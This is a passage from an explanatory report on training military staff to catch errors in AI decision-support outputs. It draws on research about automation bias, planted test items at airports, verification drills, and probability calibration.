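| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right on 70% of the 40 mammograms. From the table, the inexperienced radiologists scored about 62%, the middle group about 64% and the very experienced about 71%. The two less experienced groups lost accuracy both by following wrong suggestions and by departing from about a fifth of the right ones.

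The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without AI. Since the scale has several categories, the radiologists may also have reached some of the wrong answers on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats simulated reading experiments as a signal that needs confirming.

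Experience mattered more in a study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 scans with and without AI. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Both studies included so few senior people that a headquarters can't count on its majors and colonels to catch what its lieutenants miss, and should put both groups through the exercise.

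These two studies measured a weakness but did not train anyone to overcome it. Hayden and colleagues ran an exercise meant to teach medical students, and those who had ranked the possible diagnoses worst before consulting the chatbot improved the most. The study's summary mentions no planted errors, and the exercise had no comparison group, so it cannot show that students became better at resisting bad advice. A military trainer could still copy the format. The exercise ran in a web application that saves each student's rankings from before and after, so an instructor can show students what the AI changed. Hayden and colleagues recommend a teacher-led debriefing for this purpose.

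### Planting items during live work

Airports plant false items in real work every day through threat image projection, which superimposes an X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife on the scan of a passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happens to between 1% and 4% of bags. When a screener suspects something and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener looks at the scan again without it; otherwise, somebody searches the bag.

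The method addresses people's tendency to get worse at finding things that rarely appear. A screener may work for years without seeing a real bomb, and an analyst whose software is nearly always right similarly has few chances to see an error.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. The odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half with a one-standard-deviation increase in a screener's score on planted images. Screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images. A section that catches 90% of planted errors will therefore probably catch a smaller share of the software's real errors.

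The average detection rate rose over the four years. Practice could explain the increase, but the airport may also have selected better staff, and screeners may have come to recognise the images. The data are much stronger evidence that planted items measure skill than that they teach it.

The system also recorded only hits and misses. It could not count harmless bags that screeners stopped by mistake, so a screener who became suspicious of everything would have scored well.

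One early plan involved a task especially close to working with AI decision support. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, Cormier and Fobes (1996) proposed planting images in a scanner that automatically searched for explosives and raised alarms. Screeners had to decide whether each alarm was real. Based on earlier research on training, Cormier and Fobes predicted that the effects of practice would last longer if it was spread over time than if it was concentrated, and that planted images would work better at unpredictable intervals than at fixed ones.

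### Building a staff exercise

No armed force appears to have published an account of a staff exercise with planted AI errors, though some may run them without saying so. The closest documented cases are research experiments, such as the one in which Australian cadets saw wrong object labels. Trainers therefore have to draw on other fields to design such an exercise.

The Berlin results suggest planting a failure in every function that the staff relies on, because people who learned to distrust one function went on trusting another. For the brigade staff in the earlier examples, that could mean:

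| What the software does | Planted failure | Evidence available to the trainee |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises reports | Leaves out families sheltering in a warehouse | The original report |
| Locates enemy units | Puts a bridging unit on the wrong river | Two patrol reports |
| Ranks targets | Puts an abandoned missile site first | A recent image of the empty site |
| Proposes a plan | Sends fuel trucks over a destroyed bridge | The engineer report |

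Trainees' files need to contain evidence against every planted error, or trainees may conclude that checking is pointless. Some correct outputs should look odd, such as a true report that a unit moved 60 kilometres overnight, so that trainees can't succeed by rejecting whatever surprises them.

The best source of errors is the unit's own model. Trainers can run it on old cases and keep the mistakes it makes. If there are too few, they can create more by changing one fact in a correct output.

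Airports have had trouble making planted items look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. A third showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene. Some items seemed to pass through other objects, and one complaint from screeners was that guns lay on top of small purses, where no terrorist would hide them. The problem affected 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray but 8% of those projected onto bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners could end up looking for flaws instead of weapons.

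Trainees can also spot a planted sentence in an AI summary by its different date format or clumsier style. Trainers can test for this by showing the summaries, without the source reports, to a few colleagues who won't take part. If the colleagues can pick out the altered summaries from the wording alone, so can the trainees. Having the same model rewrite the whole page with the false fact included should remove most of these traces, but someone must then check that the rewrite introduced no other errors.

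The difficulty of planted errors also matters. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy images when the average detection rate approaches 90%, since a test that nearly everyone passes cannot distinguish levels of skill. Airports replace their images slowly (the one in the study changed at least 10% a year), but a military staff whose members discuss the errors with each other will need new ones much faster.

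### How many errors to plant

A realistic error rate gives trainees very little practice. If a share *e* of outputs is wrong, the chance that *n* outputs contain at least one error is:

**chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ**

Suppose that the unit's software is wrong 2% of the time and each trainee sees 50 outputs. Each trainee then has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of seeing at least one error. In a class of 25, about nine people would see none and would leave trusting the software more than when they arrived. A trainee would need to see 149 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. Seeing six errors on average would take 300 outputs, or 15 hours at three minutes per output.

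Trainers can solve this by planting more errors. At 30%, the rate in the main part of the mammography study, 50 outputs contain 15. But trainees may then carry the wrong expectation back to work. Suppose that a certain warning sign, such as a place name that appears nowhere else in the day's reporting, occurs in 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones:

| Of 1,000 outputs | Exercise (30% wrong) | Daily work (2% wrong) |
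|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs with the sign | 240 | 16 |
| Right outputs with the sign | 70 | 98 |
| Chance that an output with the sign is wrong | 77% | 14% |

An analyst who rejects every output with the sign will be right three times out of four in the exercise but wrong six times out of seven at work. The sign is still a good reason to open the source reports, so the exercise should reward analysts for checking those reports when they see the sign, not for rejecting the output immediately.

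A high rate of planted errors may not make people too suspicious, despite the arithmetic. The radiologists saw wrong suggestions 30% of the time and still missed most of them, so planting many errors does not by itself make people wary. People have to notice the errors or have them pointed out.

Anthis and colleagues had participants watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures, and showed them a summary of the results. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, while the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents if the tool had kept failing at the same rates. Participants who saw only one failure therefore undervalued the tool most, although they may also have doubted their ability to write the prompts or not wanted to make the effort. The experiment measured willingness to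 use the tool, so it cannot show whether seeing more failures helps people tell good outputs from bad.

A sensible compromise is to plant many errors in practice sessions and few in regular exercises. In a practice session, a quarter of the outputs could be wrong, and the instructor would tell trainees at the end that the software's normal error rate is far lower, and what it is. Afterwards, the trainer could plant errors at irregular intervals in 2% of the outputs that the staff handles in its regular exercises, which is rare enough for trainees to practise staying alert.

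The routine errors would take time to add up to a useful score. Buser and colleagues found that airports needed about 100 planted images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of a test *k* times as long:

**new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × old reliability]**

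For a test with ten planted errors, *k* is 0.1 and the result is about 0.19. If staff officers vary about as much as screeners do, four-fifths of the variation in their scores would be due to luck.

A fixed pass mark has a similar problem. Under the sample objective of catching 8 errors out of 10, a trainee who catches 80% in the long run would fail about one time in three. One exercise is enough to judge a whole class, but a force that wants to withhold somebody's certificate needs to test that person on many more planted errors. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 where scores have consequences for individuals, and reaching it took an average of 214 images per screener. An analyst who handles 40 AI outputs a day in exercises, with errors planted in 2% of them, would need about 270 working days to see 214 planted errors.

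### Warnings and debriefings

Everyone in the Berlin experiments heard that the aid might fail, but most of those who received only this warning still overlooked the first fault the aid missed. A general warning therefore doesn't spoil an exercise. Airport screeners also know that the system plants images. Trainees shouldn't know how many errors an exercise contains or where they are.

A fixed number of planted errors is especially easy to exploit. If every exercise contains one bad summary, people will stop looking once they have found it. Buser and colleagues mention a related danger at airports, where screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted item. Trainers can make the number of errors less predictable by planting two in some outputs and running some sessions with none.

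It is less clear how much guidance to give during practice. In *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions*, van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues (2024) had 45 pilots diagnose autopilot failures in a simulator. Some knew about the failures beforehand and had full guidance, some had no foreknowledge but a little guidance, and some had neither. A staff college could set up a similar comparison.

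Debriefing matters because a trainee who accepts an error and never finds out wrongly learns that accepting it was fine. Bahner and colleagues had trainees write down every fault they noticed, then went through the list with them after each 20-minute session so that nobody overlooked the aid's misses. Airports give feedback within seconds, but a staff exercise can wait until the end of a batch so that the first revealed error doesn't put everyone on guard for the rest.

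Finding out why somebody accepted an error also helps. Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as participants had decided about the final false diagnosis, and asked them what the aid had said, which readings they had opened and how those readings related to each other. Of the eleven people who had followed the false diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed, four had opened them all but seemed not to have taken in what they saw, and one had apparently seen the contradiction and followed the aid anyway.

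An instructor can ask the same questions about the planted error that put the bridging unit on the wrong river. An analyst who never opened the patrol reports needs a checking routine. One who opened them but can't say which river they named wasn't reading attentively, and might do better if the routine required writing the name down. An analyst who noticed the conflict but accepted the software's answer should explain why, since the reason may be a mistaken belief about the model or a reluctance to delay the briefing. The instructor should spend as much time on the correct outputs that people rejected as on the errors they accepted.

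### Damaged trust and leaks

Planted errors lower people's stated trust, which raises the objection that they will turn people against useful software. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, stated trust dropped sharply after an early failure, recovered slowly over the next ten or so correct diagnoses, and never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. In the experiment that tested people a week after training, however, differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the test.

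Lower trust isn't necessarily harmful, because trust may have been too high to begin with. It would do harm if trainees rejected correct advice, but the Berlin experiments concentrated on wrong advice and missed faults. If trainees' acceptance of correct advice falls by more than the margin set in advance, trainers should plant fewer errors or show more of the software's successes.

Planted errors could also damage trust in the trainers. Staff who suspect that any strange report may be a test could dismiss a real one. Airports guard against this with software that immediately identifies planted images, but the software can fail. In 2006 a screener in Atlanta saw what looked like a bomb and pressed the button that should have identified it as a test. According to AviationPros, the software failed to respond, and officials closed the checkpoints for two hours and delayed arriving flights by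 at least 90 minutes. The screener and her supervisor acted correctly, and trainees should likewise learn to treat an output as real until the exercise staff confirm otherwise.

A more frightening leak happened in the military on November 9, 1979, when test data showing a missile attack reached the live computers of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for such attacks. According to an official memo from the National Security Archive, the immediate cause was that somebody had inadvertently fed a test scenario into the warning system. The data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to establish that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. NORAD then spent $16 million on a separate off-site test facility, which, as Gizmodo recounts, government auditors considered absolutely necessary.

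In another NORAD test, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent test data out as real. This time nobody was misled for long because, according to a memo in the National Security Archive, NORAD had notified all users 72 hours in advance, switched on lights to show that a test was running, and kept an open voice line to everyone involved.

A false AI summary could spread less visibly than a missile warning. An officer might paste it into a real briefing, or save it to a shared folder where a language model later retrieves it and repeats it as fact. The safest arrangement is a separate copy of the software with old or invented data and no connection to live networks. Each planted output should carry a tag that trainees can't see but that lets the network block the output. One person should keep a register of these outputs and account for every copy afterwards.

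Airports accept the risk of planting test items in live work because a screener who stops a bag mostly just delays a passenger. A planted error in a live target list could kill people if one safeguard failed, so targeting staffs should face such errors only in exercises.

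## Verification drills

An analyst who accepts a planted error without opening the patrol reports needs a verification drill, rehearsed until it holds up under time pressure. One for a staff section could have five steps:

| Step | What the analyst does | Error it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Writes down an answer, or "don't know", before opening the AI output | Wrong advice that conflicts with what the analyst already knows |
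| Compare | Opens the output and marks where it differs from the estimate | Wrong advice, and the analyst's own mistakes |
| Trace | Looks up the claims the decision depends on, in sources the model did not supply | False or outdated claims |
| Search | Looks in the original reports for important facts that the output leaves out | Omissions |
| Decide and log | Accepts, amends, rejects or refers the output upward, and records why | Accepting or rejecting out of habit |

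Suppose an AI summary places the enemy bridging unit on the northern river. Before opening the summary, the analyst writes "southern river, fairly sure", based on yesterday's map. Because the two answers conflict, the analyst opens the patrol reports, and both place the unit on the southern river. The analyst then searches all forty reports for words such as "families" and "shelter", and finds a warehouse report that the summary left out. The analyst corrects the location in the summary, adds the missing information, and logs the report numbers. If the patrol reports had placed the unit on the northern river, the same routine would have corrected the analyst's estimate instead.

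Trainees have to trace claims using sources from the section's own files, because a language model can misquote a report or cite one that doesn't exist. The model's explanation of its answer isn't independent evidence either.

Researchers have tested parts of this routine, mostly on students and online volunteers, but apparently never the whole of it.

### Estimating before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked people to look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and choose a replacement. The analysis covered 199 people. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for it,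 or had to click to see it.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Designs that made people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The three designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people with no AI. Their overall performance barely improved. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people using the designs found the ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately.

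The three designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer writing down an answer over waiting 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a section that chose its drill by survey might choose badly.

A later test found a clearer benefit from answering before consulting AI. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People without AI got 33% right. Those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49% right, and those who answered alone before consulting it got 67%.

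ChatGPT's answers were always correct in this experiment, so the results can't show whether answering first helps people reject wrong advice. The gain may have come from consulting ChatGPT more often. The 41 people who had it from the start used only 26 prompts between them, so at least 15 never consulted it. The 39 who answered first used 52. More frequent consultation would be useful for staff who ignore good software.

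Answering first also leaves many mistakes uncorrected. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), 400 people answered difficult reasoning questions alone and then again with advice from GPT-4o, half of which was wrong. Accuracy rose from 36% to 46%, but it would have reached 62% if people had chosen the right answer whenever either their own answer or the advice was right.

The researchers also tried three changes to the advice. On the reasoning questions, people relied on the advice more appropriately when they got a short reminder to verify it. Highlighting uncertain words, or giving the reasoning without the answer, helped people resist wrong advice but apparently also made them less willing to accept right advice. When people estimated the number of beans in a jar, none of the three changes improved appropriate reliance. In some cases, people's confidence rose more after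 they had made the wrong choice about the advice than after the right one, so feeling sure isn't a good reason for analysts to skip the later steps.

The main risk of having analysts estimate first is that they will keep their own answer even when the AI's is better, which Berger and colleagues found people often do. Instructors should therefore teach analysts to treat a disagreement with the AI as a reason to open the sources, not as proof that they are right.

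Nobody can summarise forty reports in their head, so before opening the software's summary, the analyst can write short answers to two or three questions the commander always asks, such as where the bridging unit is. "Don't know" is a useful answer because it shows where the analyst has no answer of their own to compare with the software's.

### Telling people to verify

Two experiments described in *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, suggest that a commander's order to check every output would do little. Students steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers told everyone that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

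In the first experiment, half of the 80 students had the aid. Those students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of six false instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

These students underestimated how often the aid announced events, putting it at 81% when the actual figure was 94%. They also scored better overall than the students without the aid, with 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, so removing it would have caused more errors than it prevented.

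The second experiment tested different instructions on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs:

| What the researchers told them | False instructions obeyed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| You must check the aid, plus a lesson on errors of omission and commission | 2.59 |

Skitka concludes that only the lesson reduced errors of commission. There is good evidence that it worked better than the usual instructions, but its advantage over the order to check could be due to chance, judging by the published averages. Each row covers only about 32 individuals or pairs, so the order may have prevented anywhere from no errors to more than one in six. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no detectable difference.

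Nothing reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six, probably because people can check a false instruction but have nothing to check when the system is silent. In a staff drill, people should therefore search for omissions at a fixed point instead of waiting until something looks suspicious. Practice may also help, since most trainees in the Berlin experiments who had experienced missed faults noticed the next one.

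The students without an aid missed almost nothing, so another option is to have one analyst read some of the original reports before seeing the AI summary, list the important facts, and then compare the list with the summary. This takes longer, but the software can't direct the analyst's attention during the reading.

Language models may weaken the habit of checking. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which people answering medical questions with AI checked facts significantly less and performed worse. It also cites a study in which several people considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense".

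Tracing also depends on choosing the right claims to check. If one of thirty statements in a summary is false, an analyst who checks three at random has a 10% chance of finding it. The chance is much better if the analyst checks the three that would change the commander's decision. Likewise, an analyst who opens four of the forty reports at random has only a 10% chance of finding the one about the warehouse. A word search covers all forty in seconds, but a search for only "families" will miss a report that says "women and children".

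### Answering for the decision

In the last step, the analyst records a decision and the reason for it. People may check more carefully if they expect to explain themselves, but the evidence is mixed.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested accountability on airline-style flights with pilots used to modern electronic cockpits. Making pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But this correlation was found afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

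Students have responded better to being held accountable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat identification task in which 52 students used an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but the study found no such difference among those who were held accountable. This is weak evidence because each of the four groups had only about 13 people.

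*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced errors of commission. In a similar test in the newer study, people who were paid for right answers consulted the AI less, overrode it more often and were more accurate.

Its five experiments also showed that people with access to AI advice almost stopped suspending judgment, although the advice was usually wrong. Payment restored only some of their willingness to do so. This is a problem for any drill that ends in a yes or a no, and a log that offers only "accept" and "reject" would make it worse. Analysts need to be able to refer an output upward or mark it as unresolved, and commanders need to treat either as a proper answer when the evidence is missing.

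A reason in the log should name a piece of evidence that someone can check later, such as "Patrol report 17 puts the unit on the southern river", rather than just say "verified". Having to write a reason may also prompt some thought. *First Impressions* (2026), a paper on AI summaries in online shopping, cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which combining AI explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

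The commander should ask about rejections as well as acceptances. If analysts have to explain themselves only after accepting a bad output, their safest choice is to reject anything doubtful. Some may already tend to do this, like the Israeli personnel in the study that Schneier reprinted. A colleague who argues against every output could have the same effect, as the AI devil's advocate did.

### Why a second checker may add little

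In Skitka's second experiment, pairs were just as likely as people working alone to miss events and obey false instructions, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in the published version. Half of the crews were pairs, in which the pilot steered and pressed the buttons while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring.

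The co-pilots were busy, which may explain part of this result. Skitka also describes "social loafing", in which people put in less effort when they share a task. In one earlier experiment, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a monitoring task as they did alone. The same conditions exist in a headquarters, where a second checker usually has other work and knows that somebody has already approved the output.

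Even a diligent second checker adds little if both checkers use the same source. Suppose the first checker misses 20 of 100 errors. If the second misses 20% of those, only 4 errors get past both. But if 15 of the 100 errors can't be found in the source they share, such as an outdated map, both checkers will miss all 15. The second can then catch at most the other 5 that the first missed, so about 15 errors get through instead of 4.

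The second checker should have a different source and task from the first. In a targeting cell, one person could compare the recommendation with the intelligence file while the other looks for a recent image of the building. Each should record a finding before seeing the other's. This won't remove every shared error, because the file and the image may come from the same mistaken report, but the pair may find errors that neither source reveals alone.

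### Forty outputs an hour

Suppose that an analyst receives 40 AI outputs an hour and needs three minutes for a full check. The analyst can fully check 20 at most, and only by ignoring the rest. If the analyst spends half a minute glancing at each of the others, the number falls to 16:

**16 × 3 minutes + 24 × ½ minute = 60 minutes**

Fully checking all 40 would take two people working without a pause. The warning that Oliverio reported, that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, can be tested for any unit with this arithmetic. If commanders won't add people or reduce the flow, the section must choose what to check:

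**priority = chance of an error × harm if nobody catches it**

The chance should come from tests of the unit's own model. The commander should set the harm scores, because they express how much worse one mistake is than another. An hour's outputs might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| AI output | Number | Chance of an error | Harm of an error | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike recommendation | 4 | 5% | 100 | 5.0 |
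| Unit location based on an abbreviated designation | 6 | 60% | 5 | 3.0 |
| Route for a fuel convoy | 6 | 10% | 20 | 2.0 |
| Other translated report | 10 | 7% | 5 | 0.35 |
| Summary for the files | 14 | 12% | 1 | 0.12 |

The first three rows account for about 91% of the expected harm and contain 16 outputs, which is as many as the analyst has time to check. If a full check catches 80% of errors, checking these 16 prevents about 40 points of harm an hour, compared with about 18 for 16 outputs chosen at random.

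Ranking only by the chance of an error would do even worse, at about 15 points. The analyst would check the six unit locations and ten summaries for the files, but no strike recommendations. Ranking only by harm is safer in this example, but it gives unit locations the same priority as any other translation, even though the model gets most of them wrong.

The formula assumes that every check takes equally long. If a strike recommendation takes ten minutes to check and a unit location takes two, the section should divide each priority by the minutes required. The section still has to check strikes with low scores, because the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify each target. If 20 strike recommendations arrive in an hour, ranking them isn't enough, and the commander has to slow the flow or find more reviewers.

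The analyst should also keep two of the 16 full checks for outputs chosen at random from the bottom two rows. Two convoy routes then get only a glance, but without the random checks the section would never learn that a type of output it considers safe has become unreliable. Two checks an hour add up to 80 in a 40-hour week, enough to notice if the error rate rises from one in ten to one in three.

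Trainees should practise choosing which outputs to check, as well as checking them. An instructor could give them the hour's 40 outputs at once, ask them to pick 16, and compare their choices with the priorities before anyone opens a source. Some trainees will probably pick the outputs that arrive first or are quickest to check.

### How a drill turns into box-ticking

People can learn to perform a verification routine without doing the thinking it is meant to prompt. The experiments in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice provide little evidence about this risk because they were short. Participants took about 15 minutes in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment and about ten in Bo and colleagues'. Bo and colleagues caution that their successful reminder, which appeared with every answer, might stop working as people learn to ignore it.

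The software can record much of what a tired analyst leaves out. Suppose that a section introduces the drill and compares its logs seven weeks apart (again with invented numbers):

| | Week 1 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Full checks marked "complete" | 100% | 100% |
| Typical time per full check | 3 minutes | 35 seconds |
| Checks in which the analyst opened an outside source | 96% | 41% |
| Estimates written before the output was opened | 98% | 60% |
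| Estimates that match the AI's answer | 72% | 97% |
| Reasons copied word for word from an earlier entry | 8% | 85% |

The rows after the first suggest that analysts now read the AI's answer, copy it into the box for their own estimate, and paste in a reason. A commander who looked only at the first row would think nothing had changed. Two people who copy the AI's answer will almost always agree, so a second signature won't reveal the problem.

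No single sign proves that the drill has decayed. Analysts get faster with practice, and their estimates may come to match the AI's because both have improved. A run of acceptances is also weak evidence, since good software may make no serious errors for days. Shorter times are more worrying if analysts also stop opening sources.

The debriefings in Berlin showed that even a full record of opened files isn't evidence that anyone understood them. An exercise that mixes planted errors with sound outputs can test whether the checks still work.

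Commanders should be careful about turning these signs into targets. If they demand three minutes per check, analysts can leave a report open while doing something else. It is more useful to choose a few entries each week and ask the analyst to show the evidence, even when the output turned out to be right.

Commanders can also use the logs to see when workload is the problem. If analysts spend three minutes on each check when 15 outputs arrive in an hour, but only 35 seconds when 40 arrive, they know how to do the checks and lack the time. The commander should then require full checks on fewer outputs or assign more people.

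## Feedback training from forecasting and intelligence analysis

An analyst who logs a decision and a reason can also log how likely the AI output is to be right, as a percentage. Weather forecasters similarly state a probability and then compare it with what happens. The same method could teach staff how far to trust a model on each kind of task.

### Calibration and the Brier score

In forecasting, calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If an analyst gives a 70% probability to each of 100 events, about 70 of them should happen. If only 50 happen, the analyst is overconfident, and if 90 happen, the analyst is underconfident.

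Calibration alone isn't worth much. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help to someone deciding whether to move a convoy today. The Brier score therefore rewards discrimination as well:

**Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²**

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Suppose that two analysts forecast the same five events:

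| Event | Happened? | Analyst A | Squared error | Analyst B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers reopen the bridge by Friday | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.00 |
| The fuel convoy arrives on time | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 100% | 0.00 |
| The enemy crosses the river this week | No | 30% | 0.09 | 0% | 0.00 |
| The enemy moves its air defences south | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Rain closes the airfield | No | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0.00 |
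| **Brier score** | | | **0.124** | | **0.200** |

Both analysts were wrong about the air defences, but B's score suffered more because B was certain. If the air defences had not moved, B would have scored a perfect 0 and A 0.084, so five forecasts are far too few to show which analyst is better.

Analysts also get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an analyst correctly believes that an event is 70% likely, the expected score is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50%, and 0.30 for reporting 100%, where lower is better.

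### How well officials and analysts judge probabilities

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a test of 1,894 officers and civilian officials at four military colleges in North America and Europe. They read 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true less than 60% of the time. The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of the participants would have done better by answering 50% to everything. They could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

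Friedman's respondents also leaned towards believing whatever statement they saw. Some were given a statement and others its opposite, for example that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, or the reverse. The average probabilities they assigned to the two statements in each pair should have added up to 100%, but they came to 110%. An AI output is also a statement, so asking "How likely is this to be right?" may draw more trusting answers than "How likely is this to contain an error?" A trainer can test this by putting each question to half of a class.

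Real intelligence work has shown the opposite bias. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. The score can be split into three parts:

**Brier score = variability − discrimination + calibration error**

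**0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016**

Variability depends only on how often the events happen, so forecasters can't change it. Discrimination measures how well the stated probabilities separate events that happen from events that don't. The Canadian analysts were very good at this, and their small calibration error came mainly from underconfidence, especially on hard or important questions. Moving their forecasts to more extreme points on the scale, such as from 75% to 90%, cut the typical gap between forecast and reality from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Mandel and Barnes chose this adjustment using the same forecasts, so it would probably help less with new ones.

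The two findings are compatible. Friedman's officials answered quickly from memory, while the Canadian analysts worked on regions they knew and had managers who reviewed their forecasts. A reviewer with 90 seconds per target is probably more like the officials. But a course that told everyone to be less sure would have made the Canadian analysts' forecasts worse.

### Whether training helps

The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team in a forecasting tournament. IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran the tournament from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers predicted events such as whether Italy's prime minister would leave office by a certain date. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team randomly assigned some volunteers to an online lesson of about 45 minutes. The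 lesson taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence.

Trained forecasters did better in all four years. These are the project's results for people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year:

| Tournament year | Trained | Untrained | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
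| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

A 10% improvement is modest, equivalent to the score falling from 0.20 to 0.18. (The project used an older version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so its published figures look twice as high.) But the training improved both discrimination and calibration, so it did more than make people cautious.

Working in teams also helped. Midway through the questions in the second year, untrained people scored the equivalent of about 0.20 alone and 0.16 in teams. Skitka's two-person crews, by contrast, caught no more errors than individuals did. The tournament teams had weeks to share news articles and criticise each other's reasoning, but a busy co-pilot would not have time for that.

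Every forecaster could see their own Brier scores, whether or not they had taken the lesson, so the experiment shows the value of instruction, not of feedback. The lesson's most useful idea for AI users is to start from the record of similar cases. Before judging whether the software has placed a unit correctly, an analyst would check how often it gets such locations right.

The evidence on feedback is mixed. Outcome feedback gives people the right answer after each case, while performance feedback compares their stated probabilities with their results over many cases. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that performance feedback reduced overconfidence. In *The effects of feedback and training* (1992), performance feedback changed how people used the probability scale, but outcome feedback didn't. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback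 reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, found that outcome feedback helped and that the gain remained after the feedback stopped. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, found no improvement from either kind of feedback. Trainers should probably provide both, since performance feedback takes little extra work once they have the answers, but they shouldn't assume feedback will work.

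Feedback can also make people less confident when they are already underconfident. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours that included both kinds of feedback. When the analysts had to give a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population, their ranges were far too narrow before the course and much better after it. On true-or-false statements about the same subject, they were underconfident before the course and more underconfident after it. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence. The study had no untrained group, but practice alone would not obviously explain why confidence fell where it was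 already too low.

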